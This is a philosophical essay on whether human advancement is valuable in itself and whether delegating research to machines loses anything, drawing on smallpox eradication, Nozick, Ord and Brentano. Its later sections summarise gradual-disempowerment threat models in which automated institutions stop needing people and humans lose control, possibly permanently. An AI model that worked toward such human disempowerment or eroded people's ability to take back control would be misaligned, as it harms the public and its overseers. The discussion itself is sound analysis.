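# Whether Human Advancement Is Valuable in Itself, and Whether Machines Could Do It for Us

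## What advancement, value in itself and delegation mean

Human advancement is lasting improvement in human knowledge, abilities, institutions, morals or living conditions that human beings bring about. Examples include the growth of medicine, the spread of literacy and the abolition of slavery. Almost everyone values advancement because it improves people's lives. Philosophers disagree about whether it is also valuable for its own sake, and the question matters more in practice now that machines do some of the research. If advancement matters only because it improves lives, people lose nothing by letting machines do the work, provided that the results are as good and reach the same people. But if it also matters that human beings do the work, people may lose something even when the results are the same.

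By this definition, a cure that a machine finds without human help is not human advancement. The definition does not settle whether the cure is worth less, because that depends on whether human involvement matters, which has to be argued separately.

### Product, trajectory and activity

The eradication of smallpox is a convenient example because it had a definite end. The World Health Organization (WHO) dates the disease back at least 3,000 years and considers Edward Jenner's 1796 smallpox vaccine the first successful vaccine. Yet in 1966 smallpox was still endemic in many countries of South America, Africa and Asia, according to Indiana University Libraries' *Towards Eradication*. The disease killed as many as 300 million people in the twentieth century alone, according to the history magazine Origins. WHO launched an intensified campaign in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia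 in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

Someone who calls the eradication of smallpox a great advance may be praising any of three things. The first is the *product*, the improved condition in which nobody catches smallpox. The second is the *trajectory*, the upward course over time, in which an ancient disease disappeared from one country after another until it was gone. Donald Henderson, the physician who led the eradication programme, spoke of a chain of infections at least 3,500 years long, and someone who admires the breaking of that chain is admiring a trajectory. The third is the *activity*, the work that brought the improvement about. Jenner noticed that milkmaids who had caught cowpox did not catch smallpox. Later workers freeze-dried the vaccine so that it could travel without refrigeration, vaccinators used two-pronged needles that gave the same dose every time,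 and health workers tracked new cases.

The product, the trajectory and the activity don't always occur together. Suppose the smallpox virus had never infected a human being. The present world would be just as free of smallpox, but no improvement would have led to it. Or suppose the virus had begun to mutate into something harmless in 1967, and the last case had still occurred in Somalia in 1977. The product and the trajectory would be the same, but nobody would have done anything to bring them about. Activity can also occur without its product. Origins describes polio as teetering on the edge of eradication. If it is never eradicated, the vaccinators will have worked for decades and greatly reduced the number of cases without ridding the world of the disease.

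A machine that eradicated a disease would provide the product and the trajectory, but not the human activity. A person who says that progress is valuable in itself therefore has to say which of these has that value before anyone can tell whether machines threaten it.

### Whether history improves, and whether improvement matters

The belief that humanity as a whole is advancing became prominent in the European Enlightenment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* traces it through Turgot and Condorcet, who both thought that scientific discovery and political freedom strengthen each other and together improve the human condition. Hegel held that history has freedom as its built-in goal. Marx kept the idea of a goal but explained movement toward it by a society's material and technological resources. Kant wrote about the human species rather than the individual and, on the encyclopedia's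 reading, claimed only that progress is possible. World wars, colonial conquest and environmental damage later made the optimism look naive. Philosophers who have revived the subject in recent years mostly defend a more modest kind of progress that is local, open-ended and liable to setbacks.

According to the encyclopedia, Enlightenment writers tended to take both the fact and the goal of progress for granted and to argue about how to explain it. But the claim that history improves is different from the claim that this improvement is valuable in itself. A historian may reject the first claim because of the twentieth century and still believe that an advancing humanity would be better than a stagnant one. An economist who is certain of the first because child mortality has fallen may see no value in "advancement" beyond the children's lives saved.

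One version of the claim that advancement is valuable is trivial. To improve is to get better, so the later condition is better than the earlier one. The open question is whether the improving itself, or the human work of improving, has value beyond that of the conditions it leads to.

### Ends and means

*Instrumental value* is the value a thing has because of what it brings about. *Final value* is the value a thing has for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the difference by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because they get what they need, and that is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure. If we keep asking, at some point the answer has to be that the thing is just good, which means it has final value. Similarly, vaccination is good because it gives immunity, and immunity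 is good because it prevents fever, pain and death. The questions would probably stop there.

A few philosophers deny that the questions have to stop. Monroe Beardsley argued that all value depends on something further, because even if a thing had value of its own, nobody could know it. The encyclopedia replies that our ignorance would not show that nothing has such value. Most people who have listed final goods have included more than pleasure. William Frankena's list, one of the longest, includes knowledge, understanding, power, experiences of achievement, adventure and novelty. It includes many of the ingredients of advancement but not advancement itself, so a defender of advancement's final value has to show that it adds something to them.

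One thing can have both sorts of value, as health may. Something can also be good for someone without being good overall. A villain's health, for example, is good for the villain, but the world may be no better for it. So a person who finds final value in advancement might mean that taking part in it is good for human beings, or that a world with an advancing humanity is a better world, regardless of who benefits.

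### Why a thing's history or maker can matter

Philosophers long used "intrinsic value" as the opposite of "instrumental value". In *Two distinctions in goodness* (2012, first published in 1983), Christine Korsgaard argued that the words "intrinsic" and "instrumental" "belong to two different distinctions" (quoted in Langton, 2007, *Objective and Unconditioned Value*). One is between ends and means, or what people value for its own sake and what they value for the sake of something else. The other concerns the source of a thing's value, which may be its own nature (intrinsic value) or its relations to other things (extrinsic value).

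If we keep the contrasts separate, a thing can be valuable as an end because of its relations to other things. Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, gives the best-known example, the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen has long since served its purpose, but Kagan suggests that the world is richer for its existence because of its history. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, add an original work of art, which people may value for its own sake partly because a particular artist made it, and a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. They consider the objection that the dress is only a means of feeling connected to someone famous. They answer that the wish for this connection may explain how people come to value the dress without being what they value it for. Their other case is a wilderness that human beings have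 never touched, which would keep its value for us even if none of us could ever go there.

If these examples hold, a proof or a vaccine might have final value partly because humans arrived at it. An identical one from a machine could lack that value, as a perfect copy of a painting lacks something the original has. The everyday phrase "valuable in itself" covers this case, because people normally use it to mean that a thing is worth having for its own sake, wherever its value comes from.

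Not everyone accepts the examples. Beardsley was unsure whether a rare stamp's value could be its own, since the Post Office could destroy that value by printing a few hundred million more without altering the stamp. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that he assumes what he needs to prove, namely that a thing can be valuable for its own sake only through properties it would keep whatever happened around it. Other philosophers say that only states of affairs have value, so the value lies in the state in which the dress exists and once belonged to Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this reverses the explanation, since the state seems to matter because the dress does. The dispute makes little difference to the question about machines. The value may belong to the vaccine because human beings made it, or to the fact that human beings made it, but either way it is lost if a machine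 makes the vaccine instead.

Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, presses a harder objection. The pen is supposed to be valuable because it was useful, and it was useful because emancipation was valuable. Tucker argues that "because of" is transitive, so the pen's value derives from the value of something else, and the pen is therefore not valuable as an end. The same applies to Diana's dress, which would be worth less had she been a villain. Tucker concludes that such objects have sentimental value. His argument seems weaker against the wilderness, where the relation that counts is the absence of human beings, because it is not obvious how value could derive from the value of an absence. It is stronger against the proof and the vaccine. If these are precious because the human effort behind them was admirable, then the final value lies in the effort, and anyone who wants to defend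 that value should defend the activity.

Langton's amendment to Korsgaard supports the same point. A man may value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage. He does not value it as an end, or as a means to some effect. Some of the pride people take in human discoveries may similarly be a way of valuing the people who made them. Erich Matthes notes in *Engaging with the Past* that people value an activity, the tea ceremony, for its history just as they value the Parthenon, and he questions the common assumption that whatever they value in this way is irreplaceable.

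### Moore's isolation test

To find out which things have final value, the English philosopher G. E. Moore proposed imagining each one existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would still be good. The test rules out things that people value only because they need them, such as a needle, which would have no value in an otherwise empty universe. Moore also compared whole worlds to argue against hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only final good. A hedonist has to prefer a world that contains nothing but pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure that also contains knowledge, love, beauty and moral qualities. Moore found that absurd. He thought personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty were by far the greatest goods and the only measure of social progress. On that view, science and medicine count as progress to the extent that they help people enjoy friendship and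 art.

Isolation, however, strips away everything outside the thing, including its past. Lincoln's pen, alone in the universe, has no connection to Lincoln or the Proclamation. The test cannot detect value that rests on a thing's history or its maker, so a philosopher who relies on it will conclude that there is none. It works even less well for advancement, because a trajectory cannot exist without the earlier and later conditions that it joins. Nobody can vaccinate where there is no disease, and the product of the smallpox campaign, considered alone, is the absence of a virus from a universe without people. Roderick Chisholm, who at first built on Moore's test, later stopped imagining the thing alone and asked instead what attitude would be fitting towards it considered as such, without regard to its circumstances or consequences. His version does not require an empty universe, but it still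 excludes the circumstances, including who did the work. A better test for the present purpose would leave the surroundings in place and change one fact about them.

### Grades of delegation

*Delegation* here means having a machine do what people would otherwise do, while people receive the product. How much is delegated depends on who chooses the aim, who works out the method and who carries it out.

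| Grade | Chooses the aim | Works out the method | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | People | People | People, using the machine |
| Assistant | People | People, with the machine's suggestions | People and the machine |
| Agent under human direction | People | The machine | The machine |
| Full replacement | The machine | The machine | The machine |

The two-pronged needle was a tool. It measured the dose, a small part of the vaccinator's skill, and left the rest of the work to people. An assistant might have read the case reports each morning and suggested where the next outbreak would come, leaving the health workers to decide where to go. An agent under human direction would have been given the goal of eradicating smallpox, a budget and some limits, and would have planned and run the campaign while people checked its reports. With full replacement, a machine would also have chosen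 which disease to eradicate, and people might not have learned of the campaign until it was over.

Real projects mix different grades of delegation. The same campaign could leave all the laboratory work to machines while people negotiate with governments. More machinery doesn't always leave people with less to do. The needle and the freeze-dried vaccine made eradication achievable, which gave many vaccinators work that would otherwise have been hopeless.

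Most people had no part in eradicating smallpox. They benefited from the work of others, as they do with nearly everything that medicine and science provide. If machines had run the campaign, most people would have done very little differently. So if anything would have been lost, the loss would have fallen on the people who would otherwise have done the work, or on humanity as a whole. "Doing it ourselves" can mean that particular people do the work or that humanity does it collectively.

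### Nozick's three machines

The thought experiment that bears most directly on delegation takes up a few lines of *The Experience Machine* (1974), by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. The passage is famous for a different thought experiment, about a device that could give people any experience they liked. Neuropsychologists stimulate the brain of someone floating in a tank, who then feels as if they are writing a great novel or making a friend. The customer picks two years of experiences from a large library, comes out briefly to choose the next two, and believes while in the tank that it is all really happening. Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug in for life, and he gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not merely have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in the tank is not brave, kind or witty.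 The tank also confines people to a man-made reality, with no contact with anything deeper.

A defender of machines might answer each complaint with a better machine, and Nozick imagined two. The *transformation machine* turns its users into any sort of person they would like to be, as long as they remain themselves. That answers the second complaint, but hardly anyone would use it to become brave and kind and then enter the experience machine. Perhaps, then, people want to make a difference in the world. So Nozick imagined the *result machine*, which "produces in the world any result you would produce" and adds to any joint undertaking whatever its user would have contributed. He found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines, and suggested that perhaps we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality.

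His wider purpose was to show that more than experience matters to us, so that nobody could assume that felt experience is all that matters in how we treat animals. The result machine is the most useful of the three for the question of delegation. Somebody in the tank who believes they are eradicating smallpox is mistaken, and the disease goes on killing people. They might refuse to plug in because they hate being deceived or care about the victims, so the refusal is weak evidence about the worth of doing the work. With the result machine, the last patient in Somalia recovers and nobody falls ill after him. The user can know exactly what happened and how, and the only thing missing is the user's own part in the work.

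The result machine isolates the value of doing better than any real case. It delivers only what its user would have achieved, so there is no better outcome to weigh against the loss of doing. Its output also depends on the user, since a lazier or duller person would get less out of it. A research system that finds a cure its owner could never have found has neither feature. Someone who feels that something valuable is lost even with the result machine must care about the doing, since the results still reflect his abilities.

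Nozick reports that people care about acting for themselves more than he argues that they are right to. People may be uneasy about the result machine because they suspect it will break down or dread having nothing to do all day, and neither reason shows that acting has final value. When he returned to the subject in 1989, he asked readers to set aside whether such machines are feasible, and claimed that we want to explore reality, respond to it and create something new in it ourselves. He added that connection with reality matters whether or not people desire it, but an appeal to what readers would choose cannot support a claim that strong. He also did not rule out limited, temporary use of the experience machine. Allowing the same for the result machine would permit a good deal of delegation.

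### The substitution test

The result machine suggests a general procedure, the *substitution test*: hold the product fixed, change who produces it, and ask whether anything of value has been lost. The new producer must supply the same thing, in the same quantity and quality, to the same people at the same cost, and everyone must know who made it. The description of the product must also leave out the producer. The product can be "a world without smallpox", for example, but not "a world that human beings have freed from smallpox", because no machine could supply that and the test would give the same result every time.

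Carrying water from a well has only instrumental value, which means it is valuable only for what it produces. If a village installs a pump that brings the same water to the same doors, nothing valuable in itself is lost. Some villagers may miss the walk, the talk at the well or the strength in their arms, but those were also products of the carrying, and the villagers can get them in other ways.

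Now suppose that someone hires a neighbour to exercise for him. The neighbour runs five kilometres every morning, and the employer's heart gets no stronger. The arrangement fails because the employer needs a fitter body of his own, and he can get one only by exerting himself. Exercise may still have no final value for him, since he may find running boring and care only about his health. In that case running is merely a means, as carrying water was, except that nobody else can do it for him.

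If a pill instead gave him exactly the effects of the run, the product would be the same either way, and whatever he still missed would be the running itself. A runner who would go out anyway, with nothing further to gain from it, treats running as an end, while one who would take the pill and stay in bed was after the product. So when a substitution fails, we also have to ask whether the loss would remain if people could get the same effects in themselves without the work.

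The smallpox campaign produced benefits of both kinds. For a child in Somalia who would have caught the disease in 1978, immunity is like the water, because it makes no difference to the child whether a person or a machine prepared the vaccine. The knowledge that the vaccinators and scientists gained from the work is closer to exercise, because they had to do the learning themselves and would not have gained it if a machine had run the whole campaign.

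## Advancement as a means to better lives

Most people who praise the eradication of smallpox would say it was good because it saved lives. The *instrumental view* applies the same reasoning to all advancement. It holds that only how well lives go has final value, and that advancement makes lives go better. If both claims are true, advancement matters because it improves lives, and it has no further value of its own.

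Philosophers use *welfare* to mean how well or badly a person's life is going as a whole, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. The first premise is a claim about value, so statistics can't establish it. It implies that if an astronomer works out the mass of a distant star and nobody's life goes better, including the astronomer's, the world has gained nothing that matters. It also implies that a meaningful life has no extra value unless the meaning makes it go better for the person living it. The second premise is factual, and it is false in some cases. For example, the chemists who developed nerve gas added to human knowledge, but the gas killed people.

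### What counts as a better life

In *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, Jason Crawford, founder of the pro-progress organisation Roots of Progress, takes the instrumental view that scientific, technical and industrial advances are worth having only because they lead to better human lives. His blog post *An intellectual core for the progress movement* describes better lives as longer, healthier and happier, with more choice and opportunity, and with such things as adventure, beauty, knowledge and exploration. He leaves open whether to add up well-being across people and whether to include animals. Including animals could change the verdict on the last two centuries. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, which mostly favours faster progress, concedes that technology may have done far more harm than good if animals count, because of factory farming.

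The evidence that advancement has helped people live longer is very strong. According to Crawford's *Why happiness is not the best indicator of well-being*, a chapter of his manifesto, a baby born in England and Wales in 1851 had about a two-thirds chance of reaching adulthood and less than a 40% chance of reaching 60, whereas over 95% of babies born there today will live to 60. The evidence that advancement has made people happier is weaker. At any one time richer people report being happier than poorer people, but in Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia average incomes have risen for years while reported well-being has stayed flat. Economists disagree about how to interpret these data. Crawford accepts them for the sake of argument, but replies that people judge their happiness against their recent past and their expectations, so the surveys measure something closer to the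 latest change in well-being than to its level. He thinks well-being consists in achieving goals and fulfilling values, and that a Canadian today, with about thirty times the income of a Canadian in 1820, can fulfil many more of them.

This protects the second premise but creates two difficulties. Crawford admits that nobody can measure well-being directly, so he has to infer it from life expectancy, literacy and similar figures. His account also makes it harder to say that a machine could supply an equal product, because he thinks people value the full exercise of their skills, whether or not any practical end requires it. He gives the example of his baby daughter, who had every need met and still wanted to crawl off her mat and pull clothes out of drawers. A scientist with the same desire gets something from finding a cure that she wouldn't get from receiving one. On the instrumental view,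 this counts because it is part of how her life goes, but it is only one part of one person's welfare and has to be weighed against the welfare of everyone who needs the cure.

### Ord's model

Even if advancement improves lives, faster advancement is not necessarily better, as the philosopher Toby Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024). He imagines a burst of progress that puts everything, including science, the economy and moral norms, a year ahead of where it would have been. On a graph of quality of life over time, the whole future curve moves one year to the left. Because the curve generally rises, people at almost any given date are better off than they would have been. But humanity will end some day, and the value of the burst depends on whether it also makes that end come a year earlier.

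In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord models the value of humanity's future mathematically. Let v(t) be the value of humanity's condition at time t, and let τ be the time when humanity ends. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve v(t) from now until τ. This assumes that value comes in rough quantities that can be added together and that each belong to a particular time. Ord's framework can include the value of art or knowledge, but a supporter of the instrumental view would include only welfare.

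Suppose quality of life is now 10 and rises by one every year, and humanity has 100 years left. Quality after t years is 10 + t, the average over the century is 60, and the total is 6,000. The table compares this future with two others, one in which everything moves a year ahead and one in which the pace of progress permanently doubles.

| Change to progress | Quality after t years | Years left | Total value | Difference |
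|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 + t | 100 | 6,000 | |
| One year ahead, same end date | 11 + t | 100 | 6,100 | +100 |
| One year ahead, end one year sooner | 11 + t | 99 | 5,989.5 | −10.5 |
| Twice the pace, same end date | 10 + 2t | 100 | 11,000 | +5,000 |
| Twice the pace, end in half the time | 10 + 2t | 50 | 3,000 | −3,000 |

When everything moves a year ahead, humanity skips the first year of the old curve, which was worth 10.5. If the end date is fixed, humanity gains an extra year at the top of the curve, worth 110.5, and comes out 100 ahead. If the end also comes a year sooner, there is no extra year, and humanity loses 10.5. Ord compares this loss to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

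For a small advancement of length δt, Ord's general formulas are (v(τ) − v(0))δt when the end date is fixed and −v(0)δt when it moves. They give +100 and −10 here. The exact loss is slightly larger because quality rises during the skipped year.

Faster progress doesn't change when humanity ends if the cause is the sun burning out or an asteroid. But it makes the end come sooner if humanity uses up its resources or destroys itself with a weapon that it would have invented eventually. Historians can show that progress has improved people's lives, but their evidence doesn't settle whether it also brings the end nearer.

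Ord disputes the inference from "later conditions are better" to "we should reach them sooner". That inference requires a view about how humanity will end, and few people who argue for faster progress offer one. He stresses that he is not calling progress bad, and his argument does not dispute that progress is better than stasis. A century spent entirely at quality 10 would be worth only 1,000, far less than even the hurried and shortened future. If progress were the only thing that could end humanity, however, stasis would be worth more once it had lasted more than 600 years.

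*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* replies directly to Ord. It argues that a civilisation destroyed by its own technology was probably confined to one planet and badly governed, so it had less value to lose, while one that lasts until an external event ends it probably achieved much more. If most of the value lies in futures of the second kind, we should act as though we are in one of them, where faster progress is good. The figures above fit this argument well. If the two kinds of ending are equally likely, moving a year ahead is worth about 45 on average, and it stays worthwhile as long as the chance of a fixed end date is above about 9.5%.

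The reply depends on those odds, though, and the essay allows that self-inflicted endings might be, say, 15 times as likely, which would turn the average gain in the worked example into a loss of about 3.6. The reply also needs the long-lived civilisations to reach a higher quality of life, because on Ord's formula lasting longer does not in itself make being a year ahead more valuable. Speed may also change the odds. Hurried people are more careless, but the essay cites an argument by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner that faster progress leaves humanity less time at each dangerous level of technology, and that richer people will pay more for safety. Ord accepts that an advancement could still be good if it skipped a period of risk.

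So the instrumental view supports speeding up only the kinds of progress that improve lives without bringing humanity's end closer. Ord suggests that this may mean hastening moral and institutional progress while delaying some technology. That is difficult in practice because discoveries spill over from one field to another. Early nuclear physicists, for example, could not have sorted their results into safe and dangerous ones.

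### Earlier generations as means

An older worry about improvement over time is that earlier generations benefit less from it than later ones. In his "Idea for a Universal History" (1784), Kant found it puzzling that earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones. He compared their work to putting up a building in which only the last generation will have the good fortune to live. He still thought this was necessary for human capacities to develop fully, since each person dies and only the species lasts long enough.

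The Russian writer Alexander Herzen rejected the idea that one generation should labour for the benefit of later ones. In *From the Other Shore*, written after the failed revolutions of 1848, he asked whether the living were to be caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a building, supporting a floor for others to dance on. He called an infinitely distant goal a trap and said that those who work need something nearer, at the very least their wages or some pleasure in the work. The German historian Leopold von Ranke objected on religious grounds. In lectures he gave to the King of Bavaria in 1854, he said that God would be unjust if each generation mattered only as a step towards the next. He held that every epoch is "immediate to God" and that its worth lies in its own existence rather than in what comes of it.

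These are strong objections to the view that the point of history is its final condition. A supporter of the instrumental view can answer them by counting every generation's welfare. In the worked example, the first year adds 10.5 to the total, whatever it leads to. Ord gives welfare no less weight for coming later, and by the same reasoning it gets no less for coming earlier. Jenner's vaccinations contributed to the eradication of smallpox, declared in 1980, but they also protected the people who received them.

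Including people in the total doesn't protect them from being sacrificed for others, however. Suppose a government could reduce quality of life to zero for the first ten years of the example to raise it by 2 in each of the remaining ninety. The first decade would lose 150 and the rest would gain 180, so the total would rise by 30. If only the total matters, the government should do it, and the people of the first decade become Herzen's caryatids. A supporter of the instrumental view can avoid this by giving extra weight to the worst off, who are usually the earliest when life improves over time, or by limiting what one generation may impose on another. Both are compatible with the claim that only lives ultimately matter. Neither would fully satisfy Ranke, who thought that an epoch had a worth of its own beyond its share in a total.

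Machines would make the problem easier if they can do the toil and have no welfare of their own, because nobody would have to toil to support other people's lives.

### What follows for delegation

On the instrumental view, nothing of value is lost in the substitution test as long as the people who would have done the work are no worse off.

If a machine can do life-saving work faster than people can, more people die when humans do it instead. In the twentieth century, smallpox killed perhaps four million people a year on average until vaccination ended it. Suppose that at any point in that period a machine could have eradicated it a year sooner. Insisting on human vaccinators would have meant letting millions of people die so that others could do the work. The vaccinators' pride and sense of purpose are part of their welfare, but they can't plausibly outweigh that many deaths.

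The conclusion is less harsh when nobody is waiting for the results. If a mathematician wants to prove a theorem that has no use, her own enjoyment may be the largest benefit anyone gets from it, and handing the theorem to a machine would be a waste. Keeping a field of work for people always has some downside, but how serious it is depends on who needs the results.

Two things complicate the case for handing over everything else. First, as Ord points out, the value of faster progress depends on whether it also brings the end closer. Machines that permanently doubled the pace of progress would add 5,000 in the example if the end date were fixed, but would halve the value of the future if the end came in half the time. Second, the substitution test holds the product fixed, but in practice who does the work today affects what people will get later.

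### Dependence and loss of skill

A village that replaces its water carriers with a pump loses nothing while the pump works. But if the pump breaks down after thirty years, the villagers may no longer own buckets or know which wells are clean. On the instrumental view, this dependence on the pump is a disadvantage, equal to the harm a failure would do multiplied by its probability.

Loss of skill also makes failures harder to notice. A doctor who no longer makes diagnoses will eventually be unable to tell when the machine has made a bad one. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen in government. Officials treat human judgement as slow and expensive, so they bypass it. Each time, people get less practice, which makes bypassing them look more sensible the next time. In the end people keep their votes and formal authority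 but lack the expertise to challenge a decision. The argument is based on incentives, and the paper does not measure how quickly the skills would decay.

The loss can begin before machines can do the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people have less reason to train for work they expect machines to take over. A student who thinks software will soon read X-rays may not spend ten years learning to read them, and the resulting shortage of radiologists is then a reason to buy the software.

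None of this shows that people should keep every skill. Hardly anyone today can make a flint axe, and nobody's life is worse for it. The skills worth preserving are those that people would need if the machines failed, or that they need to check the machines' work. Keeping some people in practice protects against machine failures and errors, and it gives up much less than refusing to delegate would.

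### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues also make a more ambitious argument, which does not require the machines to break down. They say economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people's work, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. A state has reason to educate people because it needs taxpayers, and it relies on soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

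If machines do this work better and more cheaply, the second reason disappears and the first weakens. A strike achieves little when the employer has other labour, and consumers without wages have little to spend. Firms and states that keep people in charge fall behind competitors that don't. The systems also affect each other, since companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying for more of it. All of this can happen without anyone planning it, even if each machine does exactly what its owner asked. According to the paper, the result could be a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly extinction.

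Their best evidence is the *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so needs its citizens less. The lack of taxation makes people less involved in politics, and rulers can use this income to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) extends the comparison, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where oil money pays for extensive benefits for citizens. Norway also has large oil revenues but remains a well-run democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. The comparison therefore supports the weaker conclusion that a state *can* neglect its citizens if it doesn't need their work, and that much depends on its existing institutions.

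Retirement is another difficult case for the argument. By Crawford's figures, 78% of 65-year-old men in the United States were working in 1880. Most people over 65 now do no paid work, and rich states treat them better than ever. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote, and that the workers who support them expect to grow old themselves. A country made up entirely of pensioners would have no such workers. Still, the example shows that voting and custom can protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while they are a minority.

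In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument treats technology as a force acting on a passive society. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and pay too little attention to the people who would organise against it. He cites the Luddites, textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the screenwriters' union that went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its tradition of protecting workers, may absorb the shock better than the United States, so he thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely.

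The point about countries is good, although Kulveit and colleagues can answer that military and economic competition would push cautious states to follow the others. The point about resistance is weaker than it looks. The screenwriters had bargaining power because the studios needed their scripts, and the claim in dispute is that people will lose this sort of power. Jedlička himself says that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. His examples do suggest that resistance is most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still depend on the people resisting. If those people win lasting rules in that period, people's loss of power may stop before it becomes irreversible.

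*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends acting early for the same reason, by passing a tax on AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax would replace lost wages, but it would also give the state an income that doesn't come from its citizens' work, which is what defines a rentier state. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this problem. Redistribution by the state makes people more dependent on its goodwill, and a government that no longer needs its citizens could repeal the tax.

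Supporters of the instrumental view should worry about this only to the extent that it affects people's welfare. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence over the economy and the state, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They call the first an enormous loss even if the quality of life never falls below today's. That claim is harder to defend for someone who cares only about how well people's lives go. If people are healthy, content and able to pursue what they value, then on this view their lack of influence is bad only because they couldn't do anything if their treatment got worse. That risk is serious, because they would have no second chance. But anyone who thinks powerlessness would be a loss even if good treatment were guaranteed has either abandoned the instrumental view or made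 self-government part of welfare.

The risk also depends less on how much people delegate than on whether they can take back control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate while keeping the means to change the goals and the rules. It counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. By that test, an agent that runs an entire vaccination campaign may be safe if health officials can still understand its reports, stop it and run the campaign themselves. A system that only advises them may be more dangerous if, after twenty years, none of them could manage without it.

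## Whether an improving history is better than a declining one with the same contents

If only how well lives go has final value, the order in which good and bad periods occur makes no difference in itself. Masny questions this in *The Shape of History*. Suppose one human history consists of three equally long periods worth 2, 5 and 8, in that order, and another has the same periods in reverse. Both total 15, so the area under Ord's curve is the same. Yet many people feel strongly that the first history is better, and that a god who had to create one of the two should choose it.

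The numbers stand for everything that makes a period good, which for Masny includes equality, knowledge, art and biodiversity as well as well-being. He also points out that the same people could live in both histories, each person as well off in one as in the other, but at a different date. The improving history would then be better for nobody. If it is still better, something about the trajectory matters in addition to the conditions in each period.

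Someone who denies that an improving history is better has to explain why it seems better. Our tendency to want good things ahead of us and bad things behind doesn't fully explain this, because people also prefer improvement in the history of an alien civilisation or one that died out long ago. A more promising explanation is that upward trends are usually useful. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) cites Fred Feldman for this reply in the parallel debate about individual lives. People who expect their children to live better than they do are more hopeful and more willing to make sacrifices, so we get used to welcoming improvement. We may still welcome it in an artificial example where the figures already include every benefit of hope.

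### Brentano on the good of progress

The view that improvement is good in itself goes back at least to the philosopher Franz Brentano. According to Masny, Brentano endorsed a general principle he called *bonum progressionis*, the good of progression. On this principle, a process that goes from worse to better is preferable to one that goes from better to worse, even if both contain the same goods.

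He tried to establish such principles by examining our preferences. In *Grundlegung und Aufbau der Ethik*, lectures he gave in Vienna between 1876 and 1894, Brentano (1952) traced the concept of "better" to inner perception. Dewalque (2019), in *Brentano's Case for Optimism*, explains that Brentano thought we sometimes experience a love or a preference as evidently correct, much as we find some judgements evident. On this view, if someone compares 2, 5, 8 with 8, 5, 2 and finds it evident that the first deserves to be preferred, they have learned that it is better. But someone else may compare them just as carefully and find neither preferable.

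Brentano also accepted that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. He could hold both principles only by treating the improvement as one more part, so that the total for 2, 5 and 8 is 15 plus the value of the rise. G. E. Moore thought instead that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, as when an ugly patch of colour makes a painting more beautiful. On his view, an improving history could be worth more than its three periods added together because of how they are arranged.

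In the 1930s Georg Katkov, a later member of Brentano's school, restricted the principle. According to Dewalque, he argued that one being's good cannot outweigh another's evil, and that the *bonum progressionis* "only holds for the domain of individual existence". A woman with an unhappy youth and a happy old age has lived through both, so her old age may make up for her youth. But the people who lived in the period worth 2 are dead by the time anyone enjoys the period worth 8. If Katkov was right, a person can consistently prefer lives that improve without preferring histories that improve.

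### Later goods and upward patterns

Most recent discussion is about individual lives. Philosophers ask why a life that begins in misery and ends in flourishing seems better than the same life in reverse, and Masny considers whether any of their answers apply to history.

Michael Slote thinks the same good counts for more when it comes later in life. Masny calls this the *temporal location account*. Frances Kamm holds the *pattern account*, on which an upward trend is good in itself, whatever caused it. She thinks a life that improves is preferable even if the later good is unrelated to the earlier bad, as when someone wins the lottery after a bad marriage. Brentano's principle is a very general pattern account.

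To compare the two views, suppose that on Slote's view the second period counts for 10% more than the first, and the third for 20% more. Suppose that on Kamm's view we add half the difference between the last period and the first, or subtract it if things get worse. The exact weights are arbitrary.

| History | Plain total | Later periods count for more | Improvement adds value |
|---|---|---|---|
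| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 17.1 | 18 |
| 8, 5, 2 | 15 | 15.9 | 12 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 16.5 | 15 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 21 | 23.3 | 22 |
| 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 26.4 | 24 |
| 9, 6, 3 | 18 | 19.2 | 15 |

Both accounts favour 2, 5, 8 over 8, 5, 2, but Slote's is hard to believe when applied to history. A person's old age may matter especially to her, but if we say that the last generation's happiness matters more than an earlier generation's, we are ranking people by their date of birth. Ranke objected to this when he said that every epoch is immediate to God.

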